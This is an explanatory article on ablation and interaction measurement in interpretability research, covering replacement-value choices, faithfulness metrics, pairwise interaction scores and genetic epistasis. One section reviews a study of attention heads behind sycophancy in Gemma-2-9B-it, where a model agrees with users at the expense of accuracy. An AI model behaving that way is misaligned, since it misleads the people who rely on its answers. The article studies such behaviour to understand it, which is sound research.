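Researchers can let the model recompute the normalisation after an ablation or reuse the scale from the intact run. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes the first approach with a chess-playing network. It zeroes every attention and MLP output after a chosen layer, and the model then normalises what is left, which amplifies it. Reusing the original scale would prevent this amplification, but later layers would receive a smaller vector than usual.

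Mean ablation causes less amplification than zero ablation when μ makes up most of a component's output. In the earlier example, where μ has length 3 and σ = 1, mean ablation lowers the output's mean squared length from 10 to 9. If μ is close to zero, the two methods are nearly the same. Resampling roughly preserves the length of each component's output, but the stream can still shrink if the resampled outputs no longer point in similar directions.

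### One donor or several

Resampling a group, unlike resampling a single component, requires choosing whether all the replacement values come from one donor or each component has its own. Suppose two heads both carry the name that appears twice in a sentence, so they agree in every natural run. With one donor they would still agree, but with separate donors one might carry "Anna" and the other "Tom", a combination that the network never produces naturally.

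*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations are hard to avoid. Mixing the coordinates of two natural activation vectors is certain to give another natural vector only if the natural set already contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take separately. A disc of radius r centred on the origin fails this condition. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. The proof also covers a group of components if their outputs are joined into one vector.

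One of their examples, slightly extended, shows how separate donors can mislead. A network makes a decision from the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

In natural runs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and don't affect the decision. Suppose all four values are 1, so y is 1. If a researcher takes h₁ and h₂ from a single donor in which both are 3, y is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and the decision correctly stays the same. If h₂ comes instead from a second donor in which both are 5, y is 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, and the decision flips. Patching h₂ alone from the first donor also flips it. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but partial cancellation does occur. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative name movers counteract the name movers.

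Using a single donor has its own drawback, because the whole group then carries the same wrong answer. If the donor swaps the two names, patching every relevant component can move the margin from 3 to −3. This effect of 6 is twice what losing the information alone would cause. Donors with unrelated names avoid this because they favour neither original name.

Resampling components from separate donors can shift their sum less than resampling them all from one donor. Suppose 100 redundant components all have the same deviation from the mean, with a typical length of 1. Mean ablation shifts their sum by about 100, and resampling from one donor shifts it by about 141. With separate donors, the new deviations mostly cancel, so the shift is about 100.5. But separate donors also give the components a combination of values that never occurs naturally, so a small shift does not guarantee a natural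 state.

Using a single donor input makes the ablated components consistent with one another, but they can still conflict with the intact components, which continue to process the original input. This conflict shrinks as the ablated group includes more of the components that carry the changed information.

### Optimal ablation

In 2024, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed computing the replacement value. For a component A, they use the constant

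a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))].

Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the intact model's output, M_A(X, a) is the output with A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. So a* is the constant that changes the model's output least on average. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, because there is no formula for a*.

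Li and Janson argue that an ablation can do damage by deleting information about the input or by spoofing, which means adding misleading information that makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should count only deletion. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose a value independently of the current input, so each deletes everything the component carries about it. None can do less average damage than optimal ablation, which uses a*, the constant that does the least damage on average. This includes resample ablation, because the average damage from a randomly chosen value is an average over possible constants and cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

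They compared the methods using GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They attribute most of what the standard methods measure to spoofing. Optimal ablation also correlated best with the ranking from paired prompts, at 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

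The differences were also large for groups. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under each method, ablating every edge outside the circuit. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared much better with the searched circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower.

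The replacement matters in restoration experiments too. Li and Janson removed the subject from factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL, then restored the outputs of five consecutive attention layers together at the last token. When they used random noise to remove the subject, restoring the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. When they used a fitted constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise but only 1.7% with the constant, so noise had made the effect look more evenly spread across layers.

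The main drawback is that the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. A greedy method such as ACDC tests so many candidate sets that refitting the constants for each one is impractical. Li and Janson instead trained the constants together with a learned mask. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses less computation by fitting each component's constant separately, for up to 1,000 steps, before the circuit search begins. But the constant that does the least damage when only one component is ablated may not do the least damage when others are ablated too.

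A large set of constants fitted jointly to one task can help the remaining network perform it, as further training helped the surviving heads in Voita and colleagues' pruning experiment. A low loss then shows only that the circuit can do the task with well-chosen constants, not that the intact model depends on that circuit alone.

### How faithfulness scores move with the method

In the same year, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much published results depended on such choices. They describe an ablation by six decisions:

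- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
- whether to use noising or denoising
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then tested the IOI circuit's faithfulness in several ways, measuring it as the percentage of the intact model's margin that remained after ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of heads and keeping the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, and the median was well over 100% when the test also distinguished token positions. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant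 only for heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

The score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. It also rose when Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for individual prompts instead of dividing one average margin by the other. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

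An example from Miller and colleagues shows why no single ablation method gives the correct circuit. A tiny compiled transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which puts the same information back. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, so methods based on resampling appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested three methods against the circuit defined by resampling instead, all three recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation also matters in trained models, where ACDC finds circuits of different sizes under two types of ablation.

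### How far interventions leave the natural range

More recently, Grant and colleagues measured how unnatural activations become under three interventions related to ablation: adding the difference between two group averages, replacing an activation with an approximate reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned part of the activation between inputs. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

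A large shift away from natural activations is harmless if later layers don't respond to the direction of the shift. A shift is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs of that kind never use. The network may then give the expected answer for reasons unrelated to its normal mechanism.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance can identify these cases. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Each detection method received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning chance. On a pronoun task, the distance from an altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to produce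 activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did. This distance never scored above 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen got better results from a test of the later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the margin disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their natural range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Resampling from separate donors creates the same kind of problem, because it combines individually normal values in unnatural ways.

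In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons, and no full activation patch did. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen also changed the residual stream at only one layer and one token position at a time, so their figures do not cover replacing many components together.

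### Lost information or a broken network

These findings bear on a serious objection to joint ablation. Interfering with enough components will break any network, so a large joint effect may not show anything about what those components do. The same objection applies to a positive interaction, which is expected when components are redundant but would also appear if the network could tolerate one disturbance and not two.

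Researchers can test this by replacing the group's outputs with values that preserve the relevant content. In the IOI task, the donor could be a sentence with the same names in the same roles and positions but different surrounding words. If, for example, donors with different names reduce the margin by 2.5 and donors with the same names reduce it by 0.2, most of the damage comes from losing the names. If the same-name donors instead reduce it by 2.2, most of the damage comes from the disturbance itself.

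The comparison is only fair if the two replacements shift the activations by similar distances. Same-name donors will often cause shorter shifts, so researchers also need to measure the distances. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* addresses this problem by comparing ablations with other disturbances of the same size. Its results suggest that differences in damage between blocks largely reflect how fragile the network is at each point, regardless of what information the ablation removes.

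The objection is weaker when a group's effect is specific to one task and survives a change of method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that ablated together five heads chosen for their importance to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by only 1.0% with either method, so the network was clearly not broken in general. However, different methods can give conflicting results, as zero ablation and resampling do for one group of 12 neurons.

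### Which replacement to use

The best choice depends on the purpose of the ablation:

- **Finding the components that carry a specific detail.** Patch from paired prompts that differ only in that detail, and use the same donor for the whole group. To measure lost information without pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer, choose a donor that does not favour either answer.
- **Testing whether the model needs a group at all.** Use zero ablation, which also removes what the group supplies on every input. Repeat the test with mean ablation to see how much of the effect depends on that constant part. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names.
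- **Ablating a large group without suitable paired prompts.** Use mean ablation and state which inputs supplied the averages. It shifts each component less than resampling does and usually causes less amplification than zero ablation.
- **Estimating the least damage that losing the information must cause.** Use optimal ablation, and fit the constants jointly for the exact group. The cost makes this more practical for a few final candidates than for a search.
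- **Checking whether a result depends on particular replacement values.** Resample from many donors, once with a shared donor for each run and once with separate donors. If the results differ, the effect depends on how the inserted values combine, and the shared-donor result is easier to interpret.

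## Measuring whether two ablations add up

### Four runs per prompt

To measure the interaction between components i and j, a researcher needs four runs on each prompt:

1. Run the intact model and record the margin, m.
2. Ablate i alone and record mᵢ.
3. Restore i, ablate j alone and record mⱼ.
4. Ablate both and record mᵢⱼ.

Putting these margins into the definition of the interaction gives

I(i,j) = mᵢ + mⱼ − m − mᵢⱼ.

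The joint run has to cover the same token positions as the single runs. With resampling, each component should also have the same donor in the joint run as in its single run, because changing the donor could look like an interaction.

The researcher calculates I for each prompt and then averages. Over N prompts, the 95% confidence interval is the mean ± 1.96 × SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the per-prompt values. Some prompts have much larger margins than others in all four runs, and calculating I within each prompt largely cancels this shared variation. The variation would remain if the researcher calculated a separate error for each of the four averages and then combined them.

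Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-2 small's early MLPs, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 32, so they defined the margin as the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this margin by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The single effects sum to 0.891, so the interaction is +0.216, with an interval of ±0.013 over 1,000 prompts. That width implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the interaction on a single prompt typically differs from the average by nearly the size of the average. With 50 prompts, the interval would have been about ±0.06.

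The clean run and the single-ablation runs can be reused for every pair. Testing all pairs among n components therefore takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs per prompt, which is 37 for eight heads and 10,441 for all the heads in GPT-2 small. With that many pairs, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so the results need a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Reading the sign

A positive interaction usually means the two components do overlapping work. In the example, ablating MLP 2 worsens performance by 0.517 in the intact model and by 0.733 when MLP 1 is already ablated.

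An exception occurs when one of the components normally hurts the answer. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 in the IOI circuit lowers the margin by 1.21, while ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25. With 8.6 already ablated, ablating 10.7 raises the margin by only 0.62. The interaction is +0.63 because 10.7 does less harm without 8.6, even though neither head can replace the other. Researchers therefore have to read the interaction together with the two single effects.

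When both single effects are positive, a negative interaction can mean that the model needs both components, that one depends on the other, or that the two ablations destroy the same information.

Independent contributions produce an interaction near zero, but there are other possible causes. Two components can overlap in one respect and depend on each other in another, so that the positive and negative parts cancel. The interaction can also be positive on some prompts and negative on others, which is a reason to look at the per-prompt values. If the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, their activations differ only slightly, so interactions tend to be small. An interval that includes zero is evidence of additivity only if it is narrow. An interval from −0.5 to +0.5 is consistent with an interaction larger than most single effects in the IOI circuit.

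### Components on one path

Two components in series often have a negative interaction. Suppose A sends its output only to B, and B adds 2 to the margin, of which 1.2 depends on A's output. Ablating A lowers the margin by 1.2, and ablating B lowers it by 2. Ablating both also lowers it by 2, because replacing B's output already removes everything A contributed. The interaction is 2 − 1.2 − 2 = −1.2, the negative of A's effect.

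If B depends completely on A, ablating A, B, or both has the same effect. The same is true of an AND gate, where a third component needs separate inputs from A and B. Ablating A while holding B's output at its clean value distinguishes the two cases. This restores the whole margin when A and B are in series, where B only processes what A sends. In the AND gate, it has the same effect as ablating A alone, because ablating A never affected B's output.

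Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the 36 pairs made up of one S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. All the interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The interaction with the largest magnitude was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating 5.5 lowers performance by 1.08 in the intact model and by 0.58 when 8.6 is already ablated. If 5.5 affected the output only through 8.6, ablating it after 8.6 would have no effect, so it must also act through other components, probably the other S-inhibition heads.

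The order of two MLPs in the network does not determine the sign of their interaction. Hanna and colleagues, who first studied the year task, described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. MLP 0 does have negative interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, between −0.29 and −0.39. But MLP 2 has positive interactions with MLPs 1 and 3, so it partly duplicates what they do. The interaction between MLPs 1 and 3 is only −0.04. All six signs stayed the same when Vaidvanathan and colleagues switched from mean ablation to resampling.

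### The same pair on three scales

Whether two effects add up also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose each of two ablations lowers the margin by 2.5 and both together lower it by 5, so their effects on the margin add exactly. The model's probability of choosing the correct name over the wrong one is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), and the model counts as accurate if the margin is above zero. The table shows the same two ablations on two prompts, with clean margins of 4 and 1.

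| Clean margin | Measure | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Margin | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Probability | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.269 | +0.38 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| 1 | Margin | 1 | −1.5 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | Probability | 0.731 | 0.182 | 0.018 | −0.38 |
| 1 | Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% | −100 points |

Measured by probability or accuracy, the components look redundant on the first prompt but both look necessary on the second. This is because probability saturates, meaning it hardly changes when the margin is already very high or very low. With a starting margin of 4, the first ablation lowers the margin with little visible effect and the second causes most of the drop, whereas with a starting margin of 1, the first ablation causes most of the drop and the second adds little.

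The margin is the default measure for transformers because the logits are a linear function of the normalised final residual stream. If the normalisation scale stays fixed, two components that write directly to the output therefore have additive effects on the margin. Researchers in other fields start from different assumptions, such as that effects multiply.

Some conclusions about the sign of the interaction hold on all of these scales. If neither ablation alone changes the margin on a prompt but the joint ablation lowers it, the interaction cannot be negative on any scale that increases with the margin. If each ablation alone lowers the margin and the joint ablation lowers it no more than the worse of the two, the interaction cannot be positive on any such scale. In cases between these two, the sign can depend on the scale.

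### Accuracy in small sorting models

The choice of scale complicates a result in Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026). Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. For each component, Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, a common guide to what can be pruned, with the accuracy lost when the component was ablated. Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation.

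Across ten models, ablating one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating the bloats jointly lowered it by 43.8. The joint drop is 14 times the average drop for one bloat, which Ye describes as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. However, if the effects added up, the joint drop would equal the sum of the individual drops, not their average. In a separate test, Ye ablated only the two most extreme bloats in each model, and accuracy fell by 25.4 points, about four times what two drops of 3.1 would give. The joint damage still exceeds the sum, but by much less than a factor of 14.

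Ye also counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, so a model could lose some of its margin on many numbers before its accuracy fell. In two of the ten models, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, so accuracy couldn't measure any further damage. The models also varied a great deal. One lost 9.0 points per single ablation but only 14.0 points in the joint ablation, which is less than the sum for even two components.

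Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of the bloats. The joint results support a different reading, at least for sorting, where ablating the two most extreme bloats reduced performance more on average than ablating the two components whose importance the gradients most understated (25.4 points against 13.9). The gradients ranked the bloats highly, and the bloats did matter as a group, though they looked dispensable when ablated one at a time. This gradient measures sensitivity to a component's weights, so it can be large where the previous sections' estimate of an ablation's effect would be zero.

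### Head pairs in a sycophancy study

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, measured pairs in Gemma-2-9B-it, a much larger model with about nine billion parameters. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used persona prompts to induce three versions of it: agreeing in order to keep the peace and preserve warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after an ablation. The table gives their results for six pairs of heads under the warmth persona.

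| Heads | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call the first three pairs synergistic and the last three redundant, describing the heads in the redundant pairs as backups for each other. But the pairs they call redundant show the reverse of the pattern in an OR gate.

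Measuring effects with KL divergence makes both labels doubtful. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two ablations shift the logits equally in the same direction, and the shifts add exactly, the total shift is twice that of either ablation alone and the divergence is four times as large. The joint effect is then twice the sum of the single effects, even though the ablations don't interact in the logits. The three "synergistic" pairs have ratios of 1.43 to 1.74, which are below 2, so their effects could be additive on the logit scale.

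If two shifts point in opposite directions, they cancel and the ratio falls towards zero. This fits the other three pairs better than substitution does. Ablating 22.11 alone caused a divergence of 0.011, but ablating it with 22.10 caused only 0.004. In the other two pairs, the joint effect is also smaller than the effect of ablating one member alone (0.008 for 22.9 and 0.007 for 22.3). Under substitution, ablating the backup as well should increase the damage. But all these values are small and have no error bars, so the differences could partly be noise.

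Jain and colleagues also ablated their six highest-priority heads together, then their top ten.

| Heads ablated | Persona | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Warmth | 0.0057 | 0.0322 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Approval | 0.0023 | 0.0138 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Conflict avoidance | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Warmth | 0.0696 | 0.0723 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Approval | 0.0519 | 0.0350 | 1.48 |
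| 10 | Conflict avoidance | 0.0606 | 0.0479 | 1.27 |

Under the warmth persona, ablating ten heads instead of six roughly doubled the sum of the single effects but multiplied the joint effect by twelve. The ratio for a small group is evidently a poor guide to the ratio for a larger one. A ratio near 1 does not establish additivity either, because logit shifts in unrelated directions would produce the same ratio on the KL scale. Repeating the measurements with a margin between a sycophantic and an honest reply would show which of these effects interact.

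### Leave-one-out and leave-one-in

Ablating a single component is a leave-one-out test of its group, while a leave-one-in test ablates every member except one. For a component i in a group G, the leave-one-in effect is the margin that i preserves when the rest of the group is ablated, Δ(G) − Δ(G without i). As with denoising and noising, subtracting the leave-one-out effect, Δ({i}), from it gives the interaction between i and the rest of the group. The comparison takes two runs per component, plus the clean run and one with the whole group ablated.

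Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used both tests on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to repeat that character's label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could not memorise them. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads.

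In the leave-one-out test, removing any one of these heads had virtually no effect on accuracy, except for Head 3, the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about 1%. But in the leave-one-in test, Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy and Head 2 alone reached 75%. The seven heads other than Head 3 together also reached about 98%. The more strongly a head attended to the correct label over the wrong one, the higher its leave-one-in accuracy. This pattern was not visible in the leave-one-out results.

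If the model guessed among the five possible labels with all eight heads off, its accuracy would be 20%. Removing Head 3 would lower accuracy by about 2 points, removing the other seven would also lower it by about 2, and removing all eight would lower it by about 80, for an interaction of roughly +76 points. Accuracy near 100% exaggerates redundancy, as in the first half of the scale example, but here Head 3 alone and the other seven together can each do nearly the whole task. Singh and colleagues call the heads "additive" because the loss keeps falling as they switch on more heads, not because the heads' effects sum.

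However, the heads only partly compensate for one another's errors. Head 3 alone gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. Head 5 alone is right on 65% of all sequences but only 56% of those 1,553, so the sequences Head 3 gets wrong seem to be harder in general.

The same problem appeared in the first layer, where three heads pass information about the previous token to the induction heads. Removing them one at a time suggested that only Head 2 mattered much. When Singh and colleagues kept only one head in each layer, they found that Heads 1, 2 and 5 could each support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The best pair, Head 2 in the first layer and Head 3 in the second, reached 90% accuracy.

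Like denoising, leave-one-in misses components that need a partner. Measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues on the IOI task show how both tests fail, because their denoising runs amount to leave-one-in for the whole model. In the table, a negative loss means that ablating the head raised the margin.

| Head | Role | Loss when ablated alone | Gain when restored alone | Interaction with the rest |
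|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | +2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | +1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | −1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | −1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | −0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when restored alone (denoising) but ranks only twelfth when ablated alone (noising). The gap is larger for head 9.6, which ranks second under denoising but 142nd of 144 under noising, because removing it improves the margin by almost half a logit. Denoising misses most of the heads that help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one that high, head 5.5 in 19th place.

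A head's interaction with the rest of the model is still a total over many partners, so it can hide opposite relationships with individual heads. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have negative totals, but their interactions with head 8.6 have opposite signs. The interaction is −0.50 for 5.5, which helps the answer partly through 8.6, and +0.63 for 10.7, which does less harm when 8.6 is ablated. Distinguishing the two cases requires ablating each head together with 8.6.

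## Double knockouts in genetics and what carries over

Geneticists ran into the limits of single knockouts long before interpretability researchers did. Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell* that only about 20% of budding yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are individually necessary for survival. Yeast can survive losing any one of the others, but that doesn't mean it can survive losing all of them, and the same is true of GPT-2 small and its later MLPs.

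*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes removing an attention head as "loosely similar" to knocking out a gene. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, instead compares ablation with methods from neuroscience. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies epistasis, the geneticists' term for an interaction, to pairs of MLP components.

### Epistasis

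A mutant's fitness is usually its growth relative to normal cells, which have a fitness of 1. If two single mutants have fitnesses fᵢ and fⱼ, and the double mutant has fitness fᵢⱼ, their epistasis is

εᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ − fᵢ × fⱼ.

The product is the double mutant's expected fitness if each mutation has the same proportional effect with or without the other. If deleting gene A lowers fitness to 0.8 and deleting gene B lowers it to 0.7, the expected fitness is 0.56. The table shows three possible results.

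| Pair | Expected fitness | Observed fitness | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Masking | 0.56 | 0.70 | +0.14 |

In the masking pair, the double mutant grows as well as the mutant that lacks only B. This happens when A contributes to growth only through B.

ε has the opposite sign to I(i,j) because ε compares remaining fitness, while I compares damage. Negative epistasis therefore corresponds to a positive interaction between ablated components.

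The two fields also predict the combined effect of an unrelated pair differently. The additive rule for logits would predict a fitness of 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.50 here, so the pair that is neutral under the multiplicative rule would score +0.06. Taking logarithms reconciles the two rules, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Yeast researchers multiply because they model colony size as a product of fitness, time and experimental factors, according to *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*.

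### Parallel pathways and duplicated genes

Two genes are synthetic lethal if the cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both, which is the genetic version of an OR arrangement. In the clearest case, both single mutants have a fitness of 1 and the double mutant has a fitness of 0, so ε is −1.

Parallel pathways are one cause. Suppose a cell can make an essential substance by two routes. Genes A1 and A2 control successive steps of one route, and B1 and B2 control successive steps of the other. Losing either route lowers fitness to 0.8, and losing both kills the cell.

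| Genes deleted | Expected fitness | Observed fitness | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| B1 and B2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| One A gene and one B gene | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |

Interactions between the routes are negative, but those within a route are positive, because deleting A1, for example, already makes A2 useless. A1 and A2 also have the same interactions with B1 and B2. Geneticists call a gene's full list of interactions its interaction profile and use similar profiles as evidence that two genes work together.

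Costanzo and colleagues found synthetic lethal interactions between genes for the elongator complex and genes for the urmylation pathway. Both groups of proteins modify certain transfer RNAs, the molecules that bring amino acids to a growing protein. The two sets of genes also had very similar interaction profiles, with many negative interactions with genes for cell polarity and secretion. Genes with similar profiles can therefore act either at two steps of one pathway or in two pathways that support the same function. Whether the genes interact with each other helps to tell these cases apart.

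Duplicated genes can also compensate for each other's loss, but double knockouts reveal less about them. Suppose A1 has an identical copy, A1′. Deleting A1 no longer blocks the first route, so deleting it along with B1 does no more harm than deleting B1 alone. The interaction appears only when A1, A1′ and B1 are all deleted. This fits the yeast data, in which duplicated genes had fewer pair interactions than other genes. Costanzo and colleagues report that genes for moving drugs and ions across membranes, 50–60% of which are duplicates, had relatively few such interactions.

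### Screening millions of pairs

The large yeast screens use a method called synthetic genetic array analysis. Researchers use automated equipment to cross a query strain, which has a mutation in one gene, with an array of thousands of strains, each with a different mutation. They select the offspring that carry both mutations and compare each colony's size with the size they expect from the two single mutants. Deleting an essential gene would kill the cell, so they use temperature-sensitive versions of these genes, which work only partly at the temperature of the experiment.

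*Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes early screens in which researchers crossed 132 query genes with about 4,700 deletion strains and found nearly 4,000 interactions. The 2010 screen used 1,712 query genes, tested about 5.4 million pairs, and found about 170,000 interactions, roughly 3% of the pairs. About twice as many interactions were negative as positive. The queries covered only 30% of the genome, but the array contained nearly all the nonessential genes, so the screen gave at least a partial profile for about 75% of all genes.

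Six years later, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, reported on about 23 million double mutants. This exceeds the roughly 18 million possible gene pairs in yeast because many essential genes were present in several mutant versions. The screen covered about 90% of genes and found some 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. About 10,000 of the negative ones were synthetic lethal pairs of nonessential genes. About 1,000 genes are essential on their own, and another 3,300 or so became essential when a particular second gene was missing.

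Profiles from this screen also helped identify what unknown genes do. One essential gene, which the researchers named IPA1, had many of the same interactions as genes that help cut and finish the ends of messenger RNA, the copies of genes that cells use to make proteins. This similarity suggested that IPA1 has a related function, and laboratory tests confirmed that IPA1 mutants process these ends badly.

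Whether interactions within a protein complex tended to be positive or negative depended on the kind of complex. Of the 97 complexes encoded mostly by nonessential genes, 20 had mostly positive interactions and 5 had mostly negative ones. Of the 44 encoded mostly by essential genes, 35 had mostly negative interactions and none had mostly positive ones. Deleting one part of a nonessential complex may disable it completely, leaving little for a second deletion to damage. Weakening two parts of an essential complex can compound the damage. But the experimenters deleted the nonessential genes and only weakened the essential ones, so the contrast may come partly from the type of mutation.

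### Choosing which triples to test

Yeast has about 36 billion possible gene triples, 2,000 times the number of pairs. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) tested 195,666 of them, or about one in 184,000. They crossed strains that already had two mutations with an array of single mutants.

Kuzmin and colleagues chose 151 of these double-mutant queries to cover a range in how strongly the two genes interacted, how many interactions each had with other genes, and how similar their profiles were. They added 31 more for validation and comparison. The array had 1,182 strains, chosen to represent the different regions of the pair network with little repetition. The researchers mostly avoided duplicated genes because these make up a small part of the genome.

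A triple mutant can be sick simply because two of its mutations interact. The three-way score therefore subtracts the effect of each pair:

τᵢⱼₖ = fᵢⱼₖ − fᵢfⱼfₖ − εᵢⱼfₖ − εᵢₖfⱼ − εⱼₖfᵢ.

Suppose losing any one of genes A, B and C leaves fitness at 1, and the only pair with an effect is A and B, whose joint loss lowers fitness to 0.8. The expected fitness of the triple mutant is then 0.8. If the observed value is 0.5, τ is −0.3. With three perfect copies of an essential gene, all single and double mutants have a fitness of 1 and the triple mutant has a fitness of 0, so τ is −1.

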